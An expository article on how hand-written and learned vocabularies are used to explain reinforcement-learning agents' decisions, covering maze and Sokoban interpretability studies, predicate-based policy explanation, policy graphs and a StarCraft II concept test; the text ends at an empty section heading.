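# Hand-written and learned vocabularies for explaining an agent's behaviour

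## What words must do to explain an agent's decisions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Warehouse robots and chess programs are agents. People who work with an agent often want to know why it acted as it did, and explaining this in language requires words for the distinctions behind the choice. "The robot stopped because the door was closed" is a good explanation only if the robot's behaviour depends on whether the door is closed and the listener knows what a closed door is. A vocabulary is the set of labelled distinctions available for stating such explanations.

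When people write an agent's rules by hand, creating a vocabulary to explain its behaviour takes little extra work, because a programmer must name a door to write a rule about it. In machine learning, training adjusts many numbers until the agent does well, and nobody names anything along the way. Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that programmers cannot design a robot's messages to its co-workers once the robot acquires complex behaviour by itself. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) similarly holds that a human and a robot can count on a common vocabulary only where an expert specified the robot's model of its task. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, use the term "vocabulary mismatch" for the case in which the listener's words do not match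 the distinctions the agent makes.

### One small agent

A program that solves mazes on a screen illustrates the other terms. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a neural network that other researchers had trained to walk through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The agent's *state* at each step is the situation as its program represents it: the walls, the position of the cheese and the agent's own position. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A policy can be a page of written instructions, but this one is a network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers that turns each state into a probability for each possible move.

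During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. To find out what the choice depended on, Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and tried to predict the agent's choice from three distances: from the corner to the cheese in a straight line, from that square to the cheese in a straight line, and from that square to the cheese in steps. A simple statistical model using these distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

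Anyone can turn such a distance into a *predicate*, a yes-or-no statement about a state, such as "the cheese is within five steps". A *concept* is the distinction itself, whether or not it has a name, and a network may use concepts that no person has thought of. Any such concepts lie in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. One layer about halfway through the maze network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 in which the high values followed the cheese around the maze. *Grounding* is the link between a word and the states or activations it applies to, so the 11 grids are a candidate grounding for the word "cheese".

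Some concepts correspond to a direction in the activations, called a *concept vector*. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show how to look for concept vectors in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They define a concept as a mapping from states, or parts of states, to a fixed set of classes. One concept assigns to each square of the board the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score w·g for each class from the activations g. The vector w is the concept vector for that class. The smallest probes take 32 activations per square and choose among five classes, so they have only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to compute the answer from scratch. These probes did far better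 than probes trained on the raw board, which suggests that the agent's network had already computed the concept.

### Why not point at the pixels?

A saliency map seems to explain an agent's decision without a vocabulary. It is a picture that highlights the regions of the agent's input, such as parts of the screen, that most influenced the decision. But people who watch an agent act over many steps tend to ask instead why it followed one course of action and not another.

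In *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati give an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent plans to jump over a skull to reach a key, and an observer asks why it does not just walk through the skull. A program that computes over pixels has no symbol for "skull". It could highlight the skull and perhaps the part of the screen that lists what the player carries, but the observer still would not learn that touching the skull without a sword is fatal. Highlighting cannot express that fact, because it concerns an action the agent did not take and a condition under which the action would have been safe. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, add that exchanging only images and motion traces puts an intolerable mental load on people once a task is complex, and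 a user study with a version of Sokoban suggests the same.

The skull example also shows that "why" can mean either why the chosen course is better than the alternative or how the agent arrived at it. "You die if you touch the skull" answers the first question and may be correct about the game even if nothing in the agent's network corresponds to it. Anyone measuring fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the agent does or computes, therefore needs to say which of the two they are measuring.

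### Four demands on a vocabulary

A vocabulary has to separate the states in which the agent acts differently. Suppose a maze agent turns left in seven states and right in three, and the vocabulary has three predicates: "the cheese is within five steps", "there is a wall ahead" and "the agent is in the top half". If the first is true and the other two are false in all ten states, any formula built from them with "and", "or" and "not", however long, has the same value in all ten. A rule based on that formula must give the same action every time, so it is wrong in at least three states.

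Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) state the general form of this limit in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. When several examples share the same features but carry different labels, every classifier makes at least as many mistakes as there are examples with the minority label. To apply this to a set of N states, one groups the states that have identical truth values. If a group has n states and the agent's most common action covers m of them, the group adds n − m unavoidable errors. The lowest possible error rate is the sum of these errors divided by N, which is 3/10 in the example. Three predicates can form at most eight groups, and k predicates at most 2^k, but extra groups lower the error rate only if they separate states in which the agent acts differently. Suppose that a fourth predicate, "there is an opening above", is true in the three right-turn states and in one of the left-turn states.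 It splits the ten states into a group of six with no errors and a group of four with one, so the lowest possible error rate falls to 1/10.

The figures for the real maze agent are not at such a floor, because distances are numbers and the statistical model combined them simply. The three distances removed 11.0 of the 28.6 percentage points of error left by constant guessing. The figures alone are not enough to tell whether the remaining error comes from missing distinctions or from the simplicity of the model.

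A vocabulary that gives every state its own predicate separates the states with zero error, but its explanations can be as long as the list of states. Explanations therefore also have to be short. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for explanation methods, includes the old maxim that a speaker should give as much information as necessary and no more. Sreedharan and colleagues apply it when they explain why an action would fail, naming one unmet condition even if there are several. Long logical formulas are also a known drawback of explaining robot controllers with hand-written predicates.

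To penalize length, Hu and colleagues score a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) by its error rate plus λ times its number of end points. With λ at 0.01, adding an end point improves the score only if it corrects more than one example in a hundred. A large vocabulary is also harder to search. By their count, ten predicates allow about 5.3 million trees up to three questions deep, and twenty allow about 940 million.

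The words also have to be grounded correctly, which is hard to establish. In the maze agent, the word "cheese" fits the 11 cheese-tracking grids only loosely. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these grids with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the parting square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11 per cent, so the grids carry something besides the position of the cheese. Moving the real cheese also steered the agent more strongly than editing the grids did, so other parts of the network must track it too.

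An explanation can be grounded in the network without being grounded in the world. When the experimenters raised a single activation in one of the 11 grids, the agent often walked towards the matching part of the maze, although there was no cheese there. In those cases, "It went there because the cheese was there" is false of the maze but close to the truth about the computation.

Finally, the words have to mean something to the listener. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a system may well invent symbols that make its own calculations more efficient, and that there is little reason to expect these to match human ones. Sreedharan and Kambhampati note that many different sets of symbols can describe the same task, and that most of them may be useless to the person who asked. They conclude that people have to supply input at some stage. That conclusion is open to challenge if a person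 can learn the machine's words, but someone then has to check that the person has learned them.

### The circular word

Because fidelity is measurable, a program can invent words to raise it, but those words may explain nothing. Suppose "leftish" describes exactly the states in which the agent turns left. The explanation "it turned left because the state was leftish" needs only one predicate and is correct in every state, including the ten states above where the other predicates failed. Its grounding is perfect by definition. But it doesn't explain the agent's decision, because nobody can tell whether a state is leftish without first finding out what the agent does there.

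Training for fidelity does produce such codes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train two networks together. A selector marks the important parts of an input, and a predictor predicts the label from those parts alone. On images of handwritten digits, the pair reached 96.0 per cent accuracy even when the selector could mark only one pixel. No single pixel shows which digit a picture contains, but the selector had identified the digit and encoded it in its choice of pixel. The paper proves that the training objective rewards this behaviour. When the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution marks at most one feature.

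Their remedy, EVAL-X, judges the marked parts with a separate network trained on random selections, which therefore cannot have learned the code. EVAL-X does not fully solve the problem. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built only from the predicted label and statistics on which words go with which label. On one set of texts, ten-word explanations of this kind scored 83.7 per cent, high enough to pass as genuine.

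In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained an "explainer" and a "layperson" to communicate about a text classifier's decisions. To rule out a trivial protocol, they barred the explainer from sending function words such as "the" and, by the end of training, hid the classifier's decision from it 80 per cent of the time. They also rewarded the explainer for matching the classifier's internal activations. These precautions are sensible, but people had to think of each one.

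Using a language model as the listener does not solve the problem either. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads explanations of a text classifier and then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. To keep the model from classifying the texts itself, the testers replace class names such as "surgeon" with codes such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues added a dummy method whose only concepts are the class names. It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every other concept-based method because linking "Class_0" to "surgeon" tells the model what the code means.

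People also don't reliably notice when an explanation is circular, so a listener's satisfaction is weak evidence that a word has content. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, asked students in Chile and Russia to rate explanations from 1 to 7. "Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen" is a hidden tautology, because a carcinogen is by definition something that promotes cancer. The Chilean students rated such explanations 0.9 points above open tautologies and 1.4 points below real explanations. For the Russian students the gaps were 1.9 and 1.0. Knowing the definition made no clear difference, but the experiments were too small to detect a modest one. *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* reports earlier experiments that explained a patient's odd behaviour by a tendency to behave that way. People found this explanation more persuasive when the disorder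 had a name.

"Leftish" has no use apart from the action it is supposed to explain. Some words that refer to the agent's behaviour can still explain its decisions. The push-direction concept that Bush and colleagues studied depends entirely on what the agent will do, and an observer can assign it only after the game. But it covers pushes many moves ahead, so it relates the present move to a plan. When the experimenters altered the plan inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed with it.

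### Three tasks under one name

"Learning a vocabulary" can mean finding the distinctions, attaching labels to them, or getting a person to understand the labels. Success at one is no evidence of success at another. For the maze agent, people did all of this themselves. They spotted the 11 grids by eye and took the word "cheese", which every reader already knew, from the game. Kambhampati and colleagues instead start from human words. They collect the words, learn which states each one applies to, and extend the list when it proves too limited. If an agent outperforms people and no human word is adequate, they suggest borrowing methods from tutoring software to teach people new concepts.

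In a study by Fukuchi and colleagues, a clustering program sorted a rocket's movements over 60 time steps of a landing game into eight groups. The labels came from three instructions a human gave during play, "fall to the left", "fall straight down" and "fall to the right". Each group was placed on that scale according to the instructions that had accompanied its movements. Five students then saw these explanations and four did not, and all nine guessed where the rocket would land in 20 recorded episodes. Guesses made with and without explanations differed significantly in two episodes. The explanations improved guesses in one and worsened them in the other, where the rocket drifted gently to the left, but most of the eight groups described movements to the right and the display stayed near "straight down". With nine students and 20 episodes, chance could account for much of this. The likely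 cause of the worse guesses is that the groups distinguished leftward movements too coarsely, which the students couldn't see from the familiar label "straight down".

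## Predicates written by hand for robot controllers

People can write the whole vocabulary for describing an agent in advance and leave a program to work out which words fit a given behaviour. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describe a system that does this for robot controllers, the programs that select a robot's actions. They point out that a co-worker who can read a robot's control code may still learn little about how the robot behaves, especially if a statistical method produced the policy. Their system lets the co-worker ask when the robot takes an action, why it did not act as expected, or what it does in a given situation. The system assembles its answer from phrases that a programmer wrote beforehand.

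### From a log to a sentence

The programmer first annotates the controller's code, marking which functions are actions and which variables describe the state, so that the system can log both while the robot runs. The programmer also writes *communicable predicates*, each with a text template for putting it into words. *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) gives the example of a test called "in_central_hallway(x)", with the text "X is in the central hallway".

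The log shows how often the robot took each action in each state. To answer "When do you do this?", the system finds the states in which the robot took that action more often than any other. It evaluates every predicate in those states and searches for the shortest logical formula that distinguishes them from the other states. Then it replaces each predicate in the formula with its text.

This procedure needs only a log and a list of predicates, so it works for very different controllers. Hayes and Shah applied it to conditional rules, a table of learned values and a deep neural network.

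The explanations can only be faithful to what the robot does, because the log doesn't record how the controller reaches its decisions. If a neural network and a set of rules produced identical logs, the system would give the same explanations for both.

### Finding the shortest formula

The formulas are in *disjunctive normal form*, which means they consist of clauses joined by "or", and each clause joins predicates or their negations by "and". For example, "(the door is open and the tray is full) or (the battery is low)" has two clauses. This form can express any distinction that depends only on the predicates, because one can list every combination of truth values for which the distinction holds. The list may be long, so the system shortens it with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a 1950s procedure for simplifying logical formulas.

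Hayes and Shah illustrate the algorithm with two predicates, C1 and C2. Suppose an action dominates when C1 is true and C2 is false, and also when both are false. The full list of conditions is "(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)". When C2 is false, the action dominates whichever value C1 has, so the algorithm merges the two clauses into "not C2". If C2 meant "a person is within reach" and the action was moving the arm, the answer would be that the robot moves its arm when no person is within reach.

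With more predicates, the algorithm writes each combination in which the action dominates as a row of 1s and 0s. It merges every pair of rows that differ in exactly one position, putting a dash in that position, and repeats this with the merged rows until no pair can be merged. The remaining rows are the *prime implicants*, clauses that cannot lose another predicate without becoming true of a wrong combination. The algorithm then picks the smallest set of prime implicants that covers all the original rows.

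To see why this last step is hard, suppose that a robot has three obstacle sensors, A, B and C, and stops whenever they disagree. Six of the eight possible combinations involve a disagreement: 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110. Merging produces six prime implicants, each covering two rows: 0–1, –01, 01–, –10, 10– and 1–0. Three of them are enough, for instance 0–1, –10 and 10–. But if a program starts with 0–1 and 1–0, it leaves 010 and 101 uncovered. No prime implicant covers both, so the program ends up with four clauses. Choosing the smallest set is a case of the *set cover problem*, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

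Even the best answer for this robot is awkward, because the vocabulary has no word for disagreement between sensors and minimisation cannot add one. The answer is that the robot stops when "A is clear and C reports an obstacle, or B reports an obstacle and C is clear, or A reports an obstacle and B is clear". This is correct, but few listeners would realise from it that the robot stops when its sensors disagree.

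The shortest formula is also not always the easiest to read. An MIT thesis, *Explainable AI foundations to support human-robot teaching and learning*, found that people cope well with many logical forms but have trouble with negated predicates and negated connectives. Even a formula as short as "not C2" can therefore be hard to read, because it contains a negation.

### Overstatement and understatement

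No exact formula exists when the agent acts differently in states with the same predicate values. In the ten-state maze example, four states share the same values for all four predicates, but the agent turns right in three of them and left in the fourth. A formula for "when does it turn right?" must either include all four states, making the left-turn state a false positive, or exclude them all, making the three right-turn states false negatives. To avoid both errors, someone has to think of another predicate that distinguishes the left-turn state from the other three.

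Overstatement can be useful when the explanation is meant as advice. Tabrez and colleagues developed a system called SPEAR for situations in which a machine knows something that a person does not, such as which parts of a building are on fire. SPEAR looks for a cheap set of predicates that describes the dangerous states, so that the person will choose a better route. Each predicate j has a cost c_j, which can be the length of its text, and x_j is 1 if SPEAR uses the predicate and 0 if it does not. SPEAR minimises

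Σ_j c_j x_j + L Σ_k Σ_j v_kj x_j

on the condition that every dangerous state falls under at least one of the chosen predicates. In the second term, v_kj is 1 if predicate j is true of the k-th state on the route that the person should take, and L is a large penalty.

The condition requires a description of every dangerous state, which rules out understatement. Overstatement is penalised only if it covers part of the recommended route. If a few squares of the central hallway are burning and the best route goes elsewhere, SPEAR can say that the central hallway is on fire. If the best route crosses the hallway, the penalty favours other words. When no suitable words exist, SPEAR can plan a different route that the available words allow.

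In a study by Tabrez and colleagues, 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics ranked three ways of giving such advice: raw coordinates, exact descriptions ("the red cereal and purple cereal"), and looser descriptions ("cereals"). Nine of the 12 said they would choose the looser descriptions for further tasks. In two simple navigation tasks, the participants tended to rank the raw coordinates above the exact descriptions. They judged which advice was clearest and most useful, so the study does not show that loose descriptions explain a policy well. If anything, it shows that people readily accept a less accurate sentence when it is shorter.

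A second study, with 38 people, compared descriptions of good and bad regions with step-by-step instructions. People given descriptions understood the situation correctly in an average of 4.1 of five tasks, compared with 1.8 for those given instructions. The two groups did about equally well at choosing the right action. The predicates were familiar ones, such as "purple cells", so the advantage in understanding may not extend to less familiar ones.

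### Why complexity defeats a hand-written list

The search becomes slow as the list of predicates grows. A clause can contain a predicate, contain its negation or leave it out, so n predicates allow 3^n possible clauses. Six predicates allow 729 clauses, ten allow 59,049, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. The worst-case running time of the Quine-McCluskey algorithm grows almost as fast, on the order of 3^n / ln n according to Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. According to Tabrez and colleagues, the algorithm takes about 60 to 120 seconds with ten predicates.

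The answers can also become too long. Hayes and Shah's system then reports that the action occurs in too many contexts to describe. This is better than listing hundreds of clauses, but it doesn't tell the user why the answer was too long. The policy may be irregular, or it may follow a simple rule for which the programmer wrote no predicate.

An extreme example is a controller that acts exactly when an odd number of ten predicates are true. This condition holds for 512 of the 1,024 combinations of truth values. Changing the value of one predicate makes an odd count even, so no two of the 512 combinations differ in exactly one predicate. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm therefore cannot merge any of them, and the shortest formula in disjunctive normal form has 512 clauses of ten predicates each.

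Now suppose the programmer adds an eleventh predicate, "an odd number of the ten hold". A single clause containing only that predicate describes the policy. To find that clause, the algorithm has to take account of combinations that cannot occur, such as the eleventh predicate being true when exactly two of the others are. If it treats those combinations as cases the formula must exclude, it returns 512 clauses again. To avoid this, either somebody has to mark the impossible combinations or the program has to ignore combinations that never appear in the log.

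Anyone can count the true predicates without knowing what the agent does, so the new word is not circular as "leftish" was. The ten predicates already determine its value, so it adds no information about the state and only makes the rule short enough to say. A vocabulary can therefore distinguish all the states and still be useless for explaining the policy.

Real controllers are unlikely to depend on whether a count is odd, but nearly all the distinctions that ten predicates allow also need more than 60 clauses. There are 2^1024 such distinctions, because each of the 1,024 combinations of true and false values can fall on either side. Formulas with at most 60 clauses, each drawn from the 59,049 possible ones, can express at most about 2^951 of them, which is fewer than one in a billion trillion.

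This counting argument overstates the difficulty in practice, because a policy that does a task well is probably much more regular than a distinction picked at random. But if a network learned the policy, the programmer still has to guess which regularities the policy has, and nobody may think of the useful word until they have studied the network's behaviour.

### Faster searches over the same kind of words

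Later systems have done more to speed up the search than to improve the choice of predicates. In tests on simulated buildings, SPEAR found a description within 50 seconds with nearly 10,000 predicates available, and its running time grew in proportion to their number. Some of this speed comes from computing in advance where each predicate is true.

The 10,000 predicates may not be directly comparable with the older method's ten, because SPEAR treats a combination such as "in the central hallway and has a fire extinguisher" as a predicate in its own right. Counting combinations, a list of n basic predicates yields up to 2^n − 1 predicates, so 14 basic predicates can produce more than 16,000. If the 10,000 include such combinations, running time could still grow exponentially with the number of predicates a person writes, unless someone limits which combinations to include.

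The predicates in these speed tests were also randomly generated regions of the map, which would mean nothing to a listener. Tabrez and colleagues assume that people will understand the predicates in real use, and they acknowledge that someone may have to engineer them by hand for each domain. They suggest that language models could help with this in future. Tabrez (2024) had made the same criticism of policy explanation methods in general in a thesis proposal, *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, and added that these methods are sensitive to changes in the environment.

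A program can also save time by considering only the predicates relevant to the question. Boggess, Kraus and Feng used such a filter in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which extended Hayes and Shah's questions to teams of agents. When a user asks what the agents do under certain conditions, the filter keeps only actions relevant to those conditions, and the program reports the most frequent one.

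Their 2025 paper deals with teams in which each agent acts on what it can observe locally. The team's records do not always show whether one agent finished task B before two others finished task C, so the program separates conditions that "must" hold from those that "may" have to hold. It still uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, but people's knowledge of the domain determines which predicates go into it. With that restriction, the program answered in under a second in all four test domains.

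The answers vary greatly in length. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, the program's formulas for "when" questions contained nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones, while a baseline adapted from Hayes and Shah's method produced 54 conditions. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the program produced 153 conditions, all uncertain. The baseline produced 267, but a person can do very little even with 153 conditions that "may" be necessary.

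Choosing predicates by relevance can also let in circular conditions. Boggess and colleagues give a sample answer to the question of when agents 2 and 4 do task C: each of the two agents must complete task C, the team must complete task A, and task B may also be necessary. The conditions about agents 2 and 4 only repeat the question. The algorithm keeps them because they help distinguish the states in which these agents complete the task from other states.

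In a test, 21 participants answered significantly more prediction questions correctly with the new explanations than with the baseline, for all three types of question. This is good evidence that the program handles teamwork better, but weaker evidence about hand-written predicates, because both methods used them and the baseline pooled separate explanations for each agent. The "when" questions covered only four agents and four tasks, so the study does not show how well people could use the warehouse answers.

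### Policy graphs

Hayes and Shah's explanations give the conditions under which an action occurs, but people often want to know what the action is for. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, address this with a *policy graph*. Each node is a combination of predicate values observed in the recordings, and each arrow is an action that leads from one combination to another. Counts of how often these occur give estimates of P(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and P(s′|a,s), the probability that state s′ follows.

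A person then proposes "desires" for the agent. A desire is a set of states and an action that would fulfil it in those states. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup, the desire to serve is the set of states in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving area, and the action "interact". For any state, the program calculates the agent's *intention*, which is the total probability of all the routes by which the agent could go on to fulfil the desire. An explanation may mention a desire only if the intention reaches a threshold that the listener sets. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

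In one example, an agent holds a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. Its intention to serve is 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5, so the program answers that it intends to serve. But the agent leaves the job to its partner almost half the time. An analysis of the graph traced this to the partner's position near the dishes, where the partner might be about to fetch one itself. The answer "serve" leaves all of this out, although a listener who also sees the number 0.505 has some warning that the agent may not serve.

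The predicates in this experiment came from earlier papers. They record what the agent is holding, the contents of each pot, the way to each important item, what the partner is holding and the partner's direction from the agent. For a kitchen with one pot, these predicates have nearly four million possible combinations of values. The kitchen's layout rules out most of them, but 1,500 recorded episodes of up to 400 steps contain at most 600,000 observations of an agent.

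*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) explains that adding predicates gives the listener a more detailed description but makes the probabilities less reliable, because the agent visits each exact state less often. The problem is worst for rare situations, which are often the ones that need explaining. The paper recommends that the person who wants the explanation propose the predicates and desires, check the program's measures of reliability and coverage, and revise the proposals if the measures are poor. Non-experts can do this too, but they are likely to need more attempts.

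The graph can be used to check the predicates without asking people. In earlier work, the group built stand-in agents that chose their actions using only the graph, and these behaved comparably to the originals. If the predicates had omitted something important to the agent's choices, a stand-in should have done noticeably worse. This tests only whether the vocabulary separates the right states. The 2025 paper leaves open whether the explanations help people, and notes that human studies may be needed to adjust them.

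A program can also choose the distinctions. Other researchers have built policy graphs with decision trees, which divide a continuous quantity where the agent's action changes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues caution that the resulting predicates may not be explainable. For example, a tree might produce "sugar_high" and "sugar_low" with an arbitrary number as the boundary. A listener with a different idea of high sugar will misunderstand these familiar labels.

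A vocabulary chosen by people may contain nothing that applies to the agent's behaviour. In one Overcooked kitchen, a trained agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the desires the researchers had proposed, and they describe its behaviour there as unexplainable. The agent may have been acting erratically, or doing something regular that nobody had thought to include. In such cases, the researchers propose that a person study the unexplained states and suggest new desires.

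## Expert terms that a StarCraft II agent did not share

A hand-written vocabulary for an agent may include a distinction that the agent does not make. In *Explaining decisions of a deep reinforcement learner with a cognitive architecture* (International Conference on Cognitive Modeling, 2018), Somers, Mitsopoulos, Lebiere and Thomson tried to detect such a case by comparing an expert's terms with a neural network's activations.

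The agent plays a small game built in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command units on a map. It controls one unit, and the map shows a green beacon, an orange beacon or both. Reaching the orange beacon earns a high reward, and reaching the green one earns a low reward. Clicking on a beacon sends the unit straight to it, and new beacons appear as soon as the unit touches one.

The trained agent always clicked the most valuable beacon on the map. This failed only when the green beacon lay on the straight path to the orange one, because the unit ran into the green beacon and earned the low reward. A competent player would go around it. The network might detect that the path is blocked without having learned to go around, or it might not distinguish blocked from unblocked paths.

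The agent's clicks are the same in both cases, so a method that works from a log of behaviour, such as Hayes and Shah's, cannot tell them apart.

### Expert terms beside network activity

Somers and colleagues built their test in ACT-R, a computer model of human thought and memory. Each record in its memory had five entries: three true-or-false values for "green", "orange" and "blocking", an action, and the 256 activations of one layer of the agent's network at that moment.

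To fill the memory, they recorded the agent during 50 two-minute games. They stored the action an expert would choose, even when the agent did something else. This gave four categories: select green when only green is present, select orange when only orange is present, select orange when both are present and the way is clear, and go around when the way is blocked. They kept at most ten records per category and chose records with widely differing activations.

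The cognitive model then predicted the agent's actions in new situations. For each situation, it retrieved the record whose activations b were closest to the current activations a by Euclidean distance, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², and predicted the action stored there. It ignored the expert's terms when matching, so in a blocked situation it could retrieve a record of an unblocked one.

When that happened, the model stored a new record that combined the current activations and description, "green, orange, blocking", with the retrieved action, "select orange". The expert never wrote this pairing, but it correctly describes what the agent does.

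### The prediction rates

Somers and colleagues ran the model 100 times, with ten episodes per run and about 25 randomly generated situations per episode, for a total of about 25,000 situations. The model predicted the agent's action correctly 70.09 per cent of the time. The rate was 99.95 per cent with only a green beacon, 89.39 per cent with only an orange one, 49.04 per cent with both beacons and a clear path, and 36.04 per cent with the path blocked.

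The paper also lists how often the model chose each action. The expert's pairings are in bold.

| Situation | Select green (%) | Select orange (%) | Go around (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | **99.95** | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Orange only | 3.63 | **88.39** | 7.98 |
| Both, way clear | 0.18 | **49.04** | 50.80 |
| Both, way blocked | 0.17 | 36.04 | **63.88** |

The paper's text gives the orange-only figure as 89.39. This is probably a misprint, because the row adds up to 100 only with 88.39, the figure used here.

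The low rates in the last two rows need careful reading because the agent never takes the expert's action for blocked situations, "go around". If the layer separated blocked from unblocked situations perfectly, the model would always retrieve a blocked record in a blocked situation and wrongly predict "go around", while its predictions in unblocked situations would always be right. The prediction rates would then be 0 and 100 per cent. If the layer did not separate the situations at all, the same mixture of records would come up in both, and the two rates would be equal. The observed rates of 36 and 49 per cent are much closer to equality than to perfect separation.

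The model did, however, choose "go around" 13 percentage points more often when the way was blocked, and with this many situations, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model matched on activations alone, so they must differ somewhat between the two situations. The difference is small. In an equal mix of the two, someone who guessed "blocked" whenever the model chose "go around" would be right about 57 per cent of the time. The difference may also reflect something that merely accompanies blocking, such as the spacing of the beacons.

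Somers and colleagues propose treating high entropy in the predictions as a warning that the agent lacks an expert's concept. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each predicted action. It is 0 if the model always predicts the same action and 1 for an even split between two. Calculated from the table, it is about 0.01 for green only, 0.62 for orange only, 1.02 for a clear way and 0.96 for a blocked one. The two situations that the model confuses have the highest values. But 0.62 is also high, and the paper's picture of the activations shows orange-only situations as a distinct group, so it is unclear how high entropy must be to count as a warning.

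### Does the agent lack the concept?

That picture came from t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points on a plane, placing similar lists close together where possible. The points fell into three groups: green beacon only, orange beacon only, and both beacons. Blocked and unblocked situations overlapped completely, so the picture showed three categories instead of the expert's four. Somers and colleagues took this as confirmation that the agent does not have the concept "blocking".

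The t-SNE picture is weaker confirmation than it looks. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE failed to show the groups in well-clustered real data, even after reasonable tuning. The picture also uses the same 256 activations as the predictions, so it cannot reveal a distinction that the network makes outside those activations.

Somers and colleagues chose this layer because they wanted one that represents whole situations and does not depend on positions. The network follows the design in *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), in which this layer helps to choose the type of action, such as a click, and a separate branch chooses where to click. Going around a beacon depends on where the agent clicks, so the network could in principle use the concept "blocked" in that branch without representing it in the layer's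 256 activations.

There are two reasons to think the layer was still a sensible place to look. First, it also feeds the network's estimate of future reward. This agent earns less when the way is blocked, so an accurate estimate would have to reflect blocking, and the 13-point gap could come from a rough estimate of this kind. Second, the other branch may be unable to detect blocking. Its two convolutional layers compute the values for each point from a small patch of the screen around it, and the unit and the two beacons may be too far apart to fit in one patch.

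The distance measure is a more serious problem, because it can miss a distinction present in the layer. Suppose one activation is 1 when the way is blocked and 0 otherwise, and the other 255 vary independently of it and of each other, each with a variance of 0.1. The expected squared distance between two records is 2 × 255 × 0.1 = 51 if both are blocked or both unblocked, and 52 if only one is blocked. The nearest record would be a poor guide to blocking, even though a single activation shows whether the way is blocked.

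Trained networks can have a similar imbalance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to classify a simple and a complicated feature of its input, and got both right on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over half of the variation in the activations and the complicated one for about 5 per cent. The groups visible in the main directions of variation followed the simple feature. In the beacon game, the presence of a beacon is a simple feature, while "blocking" is a relation between three positions. One might therefore see three groups even if the network did compute "blocking".

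The limit of ten records per category probably adds errors too. In orange-only situations the model chose a wrong action 11.6 per cent of the time, although these situations form their own group in the picture. The model may confuse situations more often than this figure shows, because an unblocked two-beacon record also carries the action "select orange" and counts as correct. Errors can also spread, since the model stores its wrong predictions and may retrieve them later. The small number of records could therefore hide a modest difference between blocked and unblocked situations, but is less likely to hide a large one.

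A stronger test would be to train a probe on each layer to tell blocked from unblocked situations and compare it with a probe trained on the raw screen, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban and other researchers did for human concepts in a chess network. Unlike a distance, a probe can give weight to the few activations that matter. If no layer's probe did better than the raw-screen probe, there would be much stronger evidence that the agent lacks the concept.

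If the probe succeeded, someone would still have to check whether the network uses the information. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most of its probes had little causal effect on the agent's actions. Bush and colleagues tested for a causal effect by adding concept vectors to the activations in levels with a short and a long route, to make the agent take the long one. The agent took it in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent with random vectors. When they tried to make it push a box along a longer route, they succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent with random vectors.

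Without such tests, the beacon study gives moderate evidence that "blocking" is absent or faint in one layer. It is much more certain that the agent's choice of beacon does not depend on blocking, but watching the agent play had already shown this.

### New combinations of old terms

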